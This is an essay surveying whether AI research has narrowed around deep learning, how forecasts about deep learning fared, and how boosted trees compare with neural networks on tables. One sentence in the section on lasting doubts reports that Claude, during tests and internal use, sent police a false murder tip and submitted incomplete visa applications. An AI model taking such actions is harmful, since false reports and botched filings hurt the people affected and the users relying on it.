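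The Jensen-Shannon distance compares papers directly, without sorting them into topics. It treats each paper as a list of terms with their frequencies, averages the two lists, and measures how far each paper is from the average. It is 0 for papers that use the same terms equally often and 1 for papers with no terms in common. If one word makes up half the terms in each of two papers, and the papers share no other words, the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71.

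### Papers on each method

In Koch and Peterson's counts, which run from 1993 to 2018, the output of methods other than deep learning is flat after 2013. They treat this as a decline because the number of AI papers grows exponentially.

Five leading conferences together accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026). A method with a steady 200 papers a year at these conferences would have fallen from 8% of the total to 1%, even if no researchers had stopped working on it.

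Whether this is narrowing depends on why someone cares about the other methods. If those methods only need enough researchers to continue, a constant number of papers is reassuring. Klinger and colleagues acknowledged that relative measures like some of theirs may underestimate the range of ideas a growing community explores. But a method with 1% of the papers will get few of the new students, and reviewers may not know much about it.

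The results also depend on which publications are counted. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted AI papers into 150 topics and found that journal articles put more emphasis on fuzzy logic (which lets a statement be partly true) and expert systems, while conference papers were more likely to be about robotics or deep learning. A count restricted to leading conferences will therefore make AI look narrower than it is. But AI researchers publish most of their cutting-edge work at these conferences, so a method that survives mainly in journals has lost much of its influence.

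### The range of topics

Klinger and colleagues measured the diversity of AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. They used an algorithm to group the papers' vocabulary into more than 550 topics, then calculated three measures: how evenly papers were divided among the topics, the Rao-Stirling index, and an index devised by the economist Martin Weitzman, which measures how different the topics are from one another regardless of their size.

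By the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stalled from 2017. Weitzman's index rose earlier and more smoothly, but it gives full weight to a topic that has dwindled to a handful of papers. The team got broadly the same results when it repeated the analysis with another way of identifying AI papers, another topic algorithm, and a sample with the same number of papers from each year.

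Klinger and colleagues explain that diversity rose as deep learning took over because researchers were starting to use the new techniques in many different settings. Topics in computer vision and language became more prominent, and those associated with symbolic AI became less so. Research could therefore cover a wider range of problems with a narrower range of methods.

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, those common in that abstract but rare in others, and calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of the word counts for each year. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, even through the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. The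 coefficient for citations also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

New terms that only a few papers use can raise the Gini coefficient, as in the example with five extra topics. Lu and colleagues found the same break when they took five or fifteen words per abstract, but that check does not rule out new terms as the cause. Computer science had been growing for decades before 2017 without a similar rise in the coefficient, which is better evidence against that explanation.

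They also found that AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Their AI category includes fuzzy logic, evolutionary algorithms, Bayesian modelling and logical reasoning, so these figures don't measure deep learning's share, and growth in any of those other fields would also have raised them.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the full texts of papers from 2015 to 2025, including 440,000 in computer science. For each year and discipline, they picked 100,000 random pairs of papers and calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between their technical terms. The average distance barely changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science, it fell in almost a straight line from about 0.98, dropping by 0.016 over the decade.

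Two random papers have little in common to begin with, so a small drop in distance can mean a large relative increase in overlap. If two papers used their shared terms equally often, a distance of 0.98 would mean an overlap of about 4%, and 0.964 would mean about 7%. By this rough conversion, the overlap between computer science papers nearly doubled.

Some of this may have nothing to do with subject matter. In the health and life sciences, Bekkerman and colleagues found that an apparent loss of diversity came mostly from licence notices, ethics statements and other standard text. They removed 105 such terms for those fields but not for computer science, where the format of papers has also become more alike. The average computer science reference list grew from 682 words to 1,261, and the name of one conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, rose from 107th to 15th among the most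 common terms. Two papers can look more similar just because both cite work from the same conference.

Format probably explains only part of the fall in diversity, because the subject terms changed too. "Language model" rose from 970th to 28th and "deep learning" from 152nd to 31st, while "data mining" fell from 85th to 239th.

These last two studies cover all of computer science. When researchers move from databases or networks to AI, computer science gets narrower, but AI may not.

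### Was the turning point 2012 or 2017?

| Study | What it counts | Years covered | When the trend changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and Peterson | Papers on each family of AI methods | 1993–2018 | Deep learning took off in 2013 |
| Klinger and colleagues | Diversity of topics in AI papers | Up to 2020 | Rose after 2012, stalled from 2017 |
| Lu and colleagues | Inequality of keywords in computer science | 1990–2025 | Began to rise in 2017 |
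| Bekkerman and colleagues | Overlap of terms in computer science | 2015–2025 | No break before 2022, slightly slower convergence since |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Keywords at five AI conferences | 2017–2025 | Language models took off after 2022 |

Most of these findings are compatible. From 2013, researchers switched to deep learning but applied it to a growing range of problems, with different networks for different problems. In 2015, someone working on images would have written about convolutional networks, and someone working on translation about LSTMs. A few years later, both might have written about Transformers, so the vocabulary would have converged later than the methods.

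Lu and colleagues attribute the break in 2017 to the Transformer, but the break came too early for that. The paper that introduced the Transformer came out in the middle of 2017, after researchers had written most of that year's computer science papers. Their graphs also use three-year averages, which blur the date of any change.

Bekkerman and colleagues tested whether the rate of decline in diversity changed in 2017 and found no significant difference. Diversity fell by 0.0019 a year before 2017 and 0.0017 a year afterwards. But their data start in 2015, so they had only three annual figures up to 2017, and the test could easily have missed a real change. The evidence fits a gradual convergence in the second half of the 2010s at least as well as a sudden break. The switch of methods around 2013 is much better established than a break in 2017.

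### Do breakthroughs use up ideas faster?

Lu and colleagues make the bolder claim that each breakthrough in AI uses up the ideas around it faster than the last one did. They argue that breakthroughs combine existing ideas, so a field that converges on one approach has fewer ideas to combine into the next one.

Lu and colleagues tested this by treating each noun in titles and abstracts as an idea. They counted an idea as "stable" in a given year if at least ten papers used it that year and at least ten used it the next. An idea was born when it first became stable and died after three years in a row without being stable. The share of newborn ideas rose sharply after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and fell back each time. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the number of living ideas in each period. The number ended up modestly below the curve after AlexNet and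 severely below it after the Transformer, and it was already bending downwards in the period of large language models. They saw a similar cycle in structural biology after two advances in determining the shapes of molecules.

The curve is weak evidence. It has six adjustable numbers, which Lu and colleagues fitted separately to each period. One period, 2012 to 2017, has only six annual figures, and a curve with six adjustable numbers can come close to almost any six figures. They concede that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion. Their papers run to 2025, but their definition can identify stable ideas only up to 2024, which shortens that period further.

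Nouns are also a crude measure of ideas. "Attention", "transformer" and "diffusion" were words in computer science before researchers named neural networks after them, so three of the most important recent ideas would not count as births. Lu and colleagues got similar results using phrases instead of single nouns, which reduces this problem but not the problem of short periods. The exhaustion claim is still a conjecture, worth testing again in five years.

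### Variety within deep learning

Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Paper Espresso* that AI research is "broadening, not converging". They used a language model to label by topic 13,388 papers popular on the AI platform Hugging Face between May 2023 and April 2026. Up to 408 new topics appeared each month. The entropy of the topics, another measure of how evenly papers are divided among them, stayed around 7.9 bits, the same as for about 240 equally common topics.

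Stable entropy would normally mean that diversity has stayed the same rather than grown. The number of new topics is probably too high, because the labels were free-form, and "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" counted as two topics. The sample covers only the 2–3% of arXiv papers that users of one platform recommended, and it starts ten years after deep learning took off. Five topics accounted for 56% of the papers: large language models, vision-language models, diffusion models (networks that generate images by removing noise step by step), multimodal language models and reinforcement learning. The first four are kinds of deep learning, and the fifth now mostly involves training deep networks.

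These figures show plenty of variety within deep learning, which counts of methods don't measure. Topics also change quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban found that fewer than 340 papers a year at the five conferences had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, almost a fifth of the total. Papers on diffusion models rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences, reports that work on safety and on agents grew, while work on machine translation levelled off.

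Research topics can change quickly without becoming more diverse, though, because researchers can all move to the same new topic. Du and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, where about a quarter of papers mentioned training with human feedback in mid-2024. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, a newer technique that scores each of a model's answers against its other answers to the same question.

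Variety within deep learning is useful if the Transformer turns out to have a flaw that another network could avoid, but it is little help if all neural networks share the flaw.

### The share of companies

Companies are a minority in AI research by number of papers. Klinger and colleagues counted every institution on every paper and found that companies made up about 10% of the institutions counted in AI, ten times their share in other fields on arXiv. The 15 most active companies took part in about a quarter of AI papers from 2015 to 2019 and almost a fifth in early 2020. Their share fell because other institutions increased their output faster.

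Company research was narrower than the rest. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors, and the company papers were less diverse by every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising and deep learning hardware. Universities did relatively more on medicine, law and ethics, and on methods such as swarm optimisation, which searches for solutions by moving a group of simple candidates.

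But the organisations with the narrowest research, after adjusting for size, included universities (Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology) as well as companies (Google and Microsoft). These estimates are very uncertain. If they are right, much of the field's diversity comes from smaller and less famous universities.

Companies' influence on AI research exceeds their share of papers. Papers with a company author received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers, and most of that gap remained after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for year and topic. About 60% of the company papers also had a university author, so companies can also influence what academics work on. According to Koch and Peterson, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent more than $6 billion.

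None of the counts include companies' unpublished research. OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its main models after GPT-3 in 2020. Klinger and colleagues expect unpublished company research to be mostly applied, so including it would make the field look even narrower. That is plausible for most of it, but a company with a promising alternative to deep learning would also have a good reason to keep it secret, so we cannot tell from published papers how much companies explore other methods.

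### Researchers who moved and researchers left behind

Many researchers have moved into AI from other parts of computer science. Lu and colleagues assigned each author, for each year, to the field (AI, systems or theory) in which they published most. Of the 918,862 switches between fields, 53.8% were into AI.

This figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because exactly half of all switches would end in AI if equal numbers of people moved into and out of the field and nobody moved between systems and theory. An author with one systems paper in 2012 and one AI paper in 2015 also counts as having switched. It is more telling that AI gained more people than it lost in every year.

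Lu and colleagues describe the researchers who moved into AI as mid-career. But in their model, the probability of moving peaks at an age of 31.8, and they define age as years since a researcher's first publication. A researcher at that point would be close to retirement, so either the description or the number must be wrong.

Some researchers have kept working on the same subjects while their field changed around them. Roth (2026), in *AI research is dead, long live AI*, writes that language processing has been "completely hollowed out and replaced by three LLMs in a trenchcoat". Roth thinks at least half of AI papers now describe a set of prompts that get a commercial language model to perform some human task. Older subjects such as parsing sentences are now called computational linguistics. Roth was responding to an essay by Mike Cook, who felt that AI had left his area behind.

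Two essays are limited evidence, and Roth's estimate is an impression rather than a count. Roth also mentions being surprised that route-planning algorithms were once part of AI. At Roth's university, they belong to operations research, which shares a department with computer science. Research on them continued after people stopped calling it AI. Some of the narrowing may have happened the same way, with researchers still studying the other methods under different names, so a count of AI papers would miss their work.

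## Has deep learning delivered what was promised for it?

If most AI researchers work on one method, it should produce roughly what people say it will. Deep learning has done far more than its critics expected in 2018, especially in language, mathematics and software. But most of this came later than its loudest promoters predicted, and several of the critics' complaints still hold.

Some of the promises were modest. In 2016, a Quora user asked Yoshua Bengio whether the hype about deep learning was justified. According to KDnuggets' *Is Deep Learning Overhyped?*, Bengio replied that he had seen people greatly exaggerate how much closer the work brought machines to human-level intelligence. He still thought deep learning might outperform people in limited domains, with significant economic benefits. In an interview quoted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, he said the work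 was useful but that people underestimated "how much more science needs to be done". Deep learning met his expectations within a few years.

Other people promised more. Elon Musk said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Andrew Ng, another prominent advocate, wrote that year that if a typical person could do a mental task in under a second, AI could probably automate it now or in the near future.

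Some critics thought deep learning could keep succeeding. In Axios' 2019 article *A reality check for AI hubris*, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos complained that the field had become too focused on deep learning, but predicted that deep learning alone could drive another 20 years of advances. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that the data supported continuing success but that nobody could tell how far it would go. Seven years later, Domingos's forecast is on course, but that does not answer his complaint that researchers were neglecting other approaches.

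### Language and reasoning

Marcus's 2018 list of ten problems is the most detailed case against relying on deep learning. Nine of the ten headings describe deep learning "thus far", so a later success does not show that he was wrong about the networks of 2018.

Those networks did have the problems he described. One program had learned to play the Atari game Breakout very well, but it failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen networks that could answer questions about a short passage. When they added one irrelevant sentence to each passage, the networks' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

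Marcus thought most of these failures had one cause, which he had studied since 1997. He had trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. He found that the networks could copy even numbers they had not seen before but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, they produced 14.

This happened because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the input for the last digit was 0 throughout training, and the weights attached to it never changed. The correct output for the last digit was also always 0, and the network learned to produce that. When given 15, which is 1111 in binary, the network copied the first three digits and put a 0 at the end, which makes 1110, or 14.

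A network trained to copy only even numbers would still fail on odd ones today. Large language models can copy odd numbers because their training text contains many odd numbers and many examples of copying. Marcus had allowed for this in principle, writing that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique", but he underestimated how much could be done with a finite amount. The examples in the training text are only part of the explanation, since language models can also use newly invented words and rules. Training on a huge variety of text seems to have taught them something about how to generalise.

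Several of Marcus's arguments no longer hold. He wrote that deep learning had no natural way to handle sentences with clauses inside other clauses, and that it struggled to draw conclusions that a text did not state. He thought it had little to offer on questions that people find trivial, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Chatbots now answer them easily. He also wrote that no training set could show someone whether to major in mathematics or neuroscience, which is now an ordinary thing to ask a chatbot. The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026), an opinion piece that is otherwise sceptical of the obsession with language, concedes that language models are "far more grounded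 than critics expected".

One of the harder challenges Marcus proposed in 2018 was a science test for thirteen-year-olds. Researchers have since moved on to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best system scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

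Hinton was too pessimistic as well. In 2017 he said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, partly because it depended on labelled data, and thought researchers would probably have to invent entirely new methods. Developers still train networks with backpropagation. They got around the shortage of labels by having networks predict the next word in a text.

### Fitting functions and building models

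The Communications of the ACM essay that credited deep learning's successes largely to the choice of problems also made a more basic objection. It distinguished between fitting a function, which only relates inputs to outputs, and building a model, which represents how something works.

Suppose that blowing air into a balloon raises a lever resting on top of it. If you measure the air and the lever many times, you can fit a curve that predicts one from the other. But you can't use the curve to predict what happens if somebody pinches the balloon, because nobody pinched it during the measurements. You could add pinching as an input and collect more data, but 20 such complications, each present or absent, make 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about a million. Someone who understands balloons can work out what the lever will do without having seen any of these combinations.

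Marcus made a similar point about causes. Children's height and vocabulary rise together, so a network can easily learn to predict one from the other, but it can't learn from this whether growing taller makes children learn words. No other method could determine that from these data alone either, so this is a limit of the data as much as of deep learning.

Language models have got further than this objection suggests. They can usually predict what happens to the lever when somebody pinches the balloon, because people have written a lot about balloons, levers and causes. They also no longer compute each answer in a single step. A current model can write out intermediate results and use them as input, so it can do more computation on a harder problem. The essay's main argument was about functions that produce an answer without any reasoning.

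The essay left open whether a function of practical size could approximate higher-level thinking, and warned against assuming so based on a few years' progress. That warning was reasonable in 2018, but functions learned from data have since handled a much wider range of tasks than speech and vision. The part of the objection that still holds is its demand for explanations, since it is still hard to establish why a network recommends surgery, for example.

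### Mathematics

Deep learning has beaten expectations most clearly in mathematics. In March 2025, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt mocked inflated claims about AI, and the discussion that followed led him to bet against AI writing a paper good enough for a prestigious journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In the same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question cannot get by with reading exponentially less of the input than an ordinary computer. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum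 Speedups* (2026), the company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

These successes were part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The share matters because finding a counterexample can be a matter of searching through enough cases.

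In 2018, Marcus hoped that AI would make its greatest contributions in areas such as automated scientific discovery. His biggest fear was that the field would get stuck on deep learning and never make them. The field's focus on deep learning did not prevent automated discovery, at least in mathematics.

### Software and the length of tasks

Many claims about AI and software now rest on one measure, the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a way to express AI's abilities in human terms. The researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

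METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and finds that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people.

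A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails at half of the tasks of that length, so nobody can hand it three days' work and count on getting it back finished. Its success rate should be higher on shorter tasks. If, for illustration, the odds of success halved whenever a task got twice as long, tasks would have to be a quarter as long, just under seven hours, for an 80% success rate (odds of four to one). For a 99% success rate, they would have to be 99 times shorter, about 16 minutes. The real curve may be steeper or flatter, but a model can have a long horizon and still be unreliable on tasks that take a person an hour.

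The exact time horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Even forecasters who follow these measurements closely have trouble predicting them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, one model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts for software much too conservative. The longest horizon in November was 27 hours, not far above the original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

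Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons are weak evidence about real work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the length of task their own staff successfully hand over to AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark estimates are extrapolations, so the gap does not prove that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But the errors that ErnestScribbler considered are too small to explain it. Unlike most office work, benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to tell when they are done.

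The most ambitious promises about AI writing software were premature. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, but it was not. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. However, a study summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that more code does not necessarily mean more finished software, because people still have to review it.

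### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work than METR's tasks are. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

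Both sides can cite these numbers. The Communications of the ACM essay noted that early AI researchers judged machine translation by how far it fell short of 100%, while people reading a foreign web page judge it by how far it is above zero. Measured from zero, the best agents have improved more than sixteenfold in just over a year, but the best one still fails to match a professional on most projects. A client who can easily check the work and try again will care about the progress from zero, while one who needs the job done properly the first time will care about the shortfall.

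Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected agents to join the workforce in 2025. Marcus predicted that people would endlessly hype agents that year, but that the agents would be far from reliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases". He was right about 2025, as the best agent in October matched professionals on only 2.5% of projects. A year later, an agent that matched them on two projects in five was still unreliable, but its uses were no longer very narrow.

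### Medical imaging

Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists combined a forecast about AI's ability with advice about jobs. The advice was wrong, because following it would have left hospitals short of radiologists. An article cited by AI Forecast Ledger in August 2026 reported that AI has changed radiologists' work but not replaced them.

The forecast about ability has proved more accurate, though later than predicted. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, gives the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read the mammograms without AI, as is usual. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, and most of those with low scores went to a single radiologist. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8%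 without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The benefit to patients is less certain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because a radiologist looked at every mammogram, the trial did not test whether the software alone would do better than a radiologist, which is what Hinton predicted.

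The result weakens one of Marcus's arguments. He wrote that the opacity of neural networks was a liability in medical diagnosis, because users might want to know how a system reached its decision. They may well want to know, but doctors can test an opaque tool as they would a drug whose mechanism they do not fully understand, by using it on half the patients and comparing outcomes.

### Driving

According to Marcus's 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Musk repeated his two-year forecast almost every year after 2015. Marcus argued that unusual situations were the main obstacle to self-driving cars. Developers have plenty of data on ordinary traffic but little on any particular rare event, and there are many kinds of rare event. His example was a Tesla that had driven itself into a parked jet. He guaranteed, correctly, that Musk would not deliver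 cars that could drive anywhere, in all conditions, that year or the next.

But driverless cars did arrive. Waymo's driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Driverless cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company said no collisions or injuries resulted.

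Marcus was therefore right about where driverless cars would fail, but they were still safer than human drivers. A car that gets confused at roadworks can have a better overall record because it never drives drunk or tired. Marcus also worried in 2018 that the whole of AI could lose its funding if driverless cars disappointed people, but investment in AI went up even though they disappointed people for years.

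### The doubts that still hold

Marcus's first complaint was that deep learning needs too much data. It no longer needs much labelled data, but it still needs far more data than people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, roughly 9,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since people also learn by seeing and handling things, and no person knows as much as a language model. But deep learning remains a poor choice for a problem with little data if nothing learned elsewhere applies to it.

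Energy is a related problem. Marcus's *Review of past predictions* includes rising power consumption among his forecasts for 2025. The International Energy Agency now expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase.

Marcus also wrote that deep learning works best in a stable world. His example was Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate the spread of flu and missed the peak of the 2013 season. It was not a deep network, but it had the same weakness. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before they release it. The model can look things up and use notes and earlier parts of a conversation, but the network itself learns nothing from the millions of tasks it then performs. Unlike a new employee, who will probably remember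 a mistake a few days later, a language model will repeat it unless somebody stores a reminder and shows it to the model again.

The complaint that has lasted best is that deep learning is unreliable. Marcus wrote that it approximates well but that its answers "often cannot be fully trusted", and mentioned a 3D-printed turtle that a network had mistaken for a rifle. The mistakes are now less silly but can do more damage, because developers let models take actions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that during tests and internal use, Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. More capable models make fewer mistakes on a given task, but people also give them longer and more consequential tasks.

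### Is a doubter refuted if the AI uses tools?

Claude used tools to score 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, and AI systems have used proof checkers, which are symbolic programs, to confirm many of the new results in mathematics. Marcus argued in 2018 for combining deep learning, which is good at classifying perceptual data, with symbolic systems, which are good at inference. Some of these successes could support his argument rather than weaken it.

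That depends on what he claimed. He forecast that "AI" would not be able to do certain things by specific dates, and he did not restrict the kind of AI. If a language model does one of them by its date with the help of a calculator, a search engine and a proof checker, the forecast was wrong.

He makes a separate claim, that deep learning needs other techniques to reach human-level intelligence. Removing a system's tools, the same test that identifies a hybrid system, would settle it. If the system fails without them, that supports his claim, however well it does with them. A proof checker can detect errors in a model's proof, but something else has to come up with the proof, and in these systems that is mostly a neural network.

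Marcus also thought that researchers should build operations like those of a computer's processor into the networks themselves. Developers instead succeeded with a simpler approach, training fairly ordinary networks and letting them write and run ordinary programs. Marcus deserves credit for saying that networks would benefit from symbolic tools. But someone who had followed his advice in 2018 and spent the next few years designing a new hybrid architecture would probably have contributed less than someone who worked on larger networks.

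Testing a finished system without its tools can also understate how much they contributed to its abilities. Developers improve models at mathematics and programming by rewarding correct answers, using ordinary programs to check millions of answers automatically. A model that solves an equation without tools may have learned to do so from a symbolic checker. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, and noted that those measures were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

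If deep learning depends on such checkers, it should do worse where nobody can write one, and there is some evidence that it does. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so deep learning may just take longer to succeed at them.

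### Scoring the forecasters

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a small website that grades public predictions about AI, had settled five of them by September 2026. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five is a very small sample, and the site picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the worst.

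Marcus has a much better record by his own count. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he scored himself as right on 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025. davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* bases its conclusion on 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter.

But many of his predictions were easy, because most things continue for another year. In at least nine of the 17, he predicted that something would continue, such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or the lack of regulation in the United States. A critic whom Marcus invited to assess his forecasts for 2024 suggested a better test: reverse each prediction and ask whether the original or the reversed version came closer to the truth. Even on that test, a forecaster could get a perfect score by predicting that little would change. The promoters were usually wrong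 about dates because they predicted large changes, and some of those changes happened later.

| Forecast | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly self-driving cars in two years | Musk, 2015 | Late, and still limited to certain places |
| Deep learning better than radiologists within five years | Hinton, 2016 | Missed the date; AI now improves screening by radiologists |
| Another 20 years of advances from deep learning alone | Domingos, 2019 | On course after seven years |
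| AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Musk, 2024 | Missed |
| No artificial general intelligence in 2025 | Marcus, 2025 | Correct |
| No AI-written paper worthy of a top mathematics journal | Litt, 2025 | Conceded in 2026 |
| No AI able to cook in an arbitrary kitchen in 2029 | Marcus, 2022 | Open, and looks fairly safe |
| No AI able to turn arbitrary published proofs into checkable form in 2029 | Marcus, 2022 | Open, but looks likely to fail |

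The last two forecasts come from a $100,000 bet that Marcus offered Musk, who had said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. Musk never replied. Marcus would have lost if a single system did three of five tasks. Besides the two in those forecasts, the tasks were understanding a film, understanding a novel, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.

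In December 2024, Marcus found someone else to bet with: Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, none of them physical. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Taken at face value, those terms are attractive to Brundage only if he thinks he has more than a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%.

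One task is to turn published proofs into checkable form, which looked hard in 2024 and no longer does. Another is to make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement, and the recent results in mathematics are at least a serious argument that AI can do this. Two others are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs AI to complete all of the other eight tasks, including the 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

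## Do older methods still beat neural networks on tables of data?

Companies, hospitals and governments keep much of their data in tables. For years, boosted trees made better predictions from these tables than deep learning did. Neural networks now do better on most tables of up to about 100,000 rows, but not always on larger tables or in some harder settings, and trees still make predictions much faster. This is the best-documented contest between deep learning and a rival, because researchers on both sides have tested their methods on the same public benchmarks.

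### How boosting works

Suppose the owner of an ice-cream stall wants to predict daily sales from the temperature and whether it is the weekend. The owner has records for four days.

| Temperature | Weekend? | Sold | First guess | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°C | No | 10 | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| 15°C | Yes | 20 | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| 28°C | No | 40 | 35 | 55 | 45 |
| 28°C | Yes | 70 | 35 | 55 | 65 |

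Boosting starts by predicting the average, 35, for every row. The errors (sales minus prediction) are −25, −15, 5 and 35, and their squares add up to 2,100. The program then builds a small tree to predict these errors. It tries every available question and keeps the one that leaves the smallest total squared error, which is "Is it warmer than 20°C?" The errors average −20 on the cool days and 20 on the hot ones, so the tree lowers the prediction by 20 for cool days and raises it by 20 for hot days. The squared errors now add up to 500, compared with 1,700 if the tree had used the question about the weekend.

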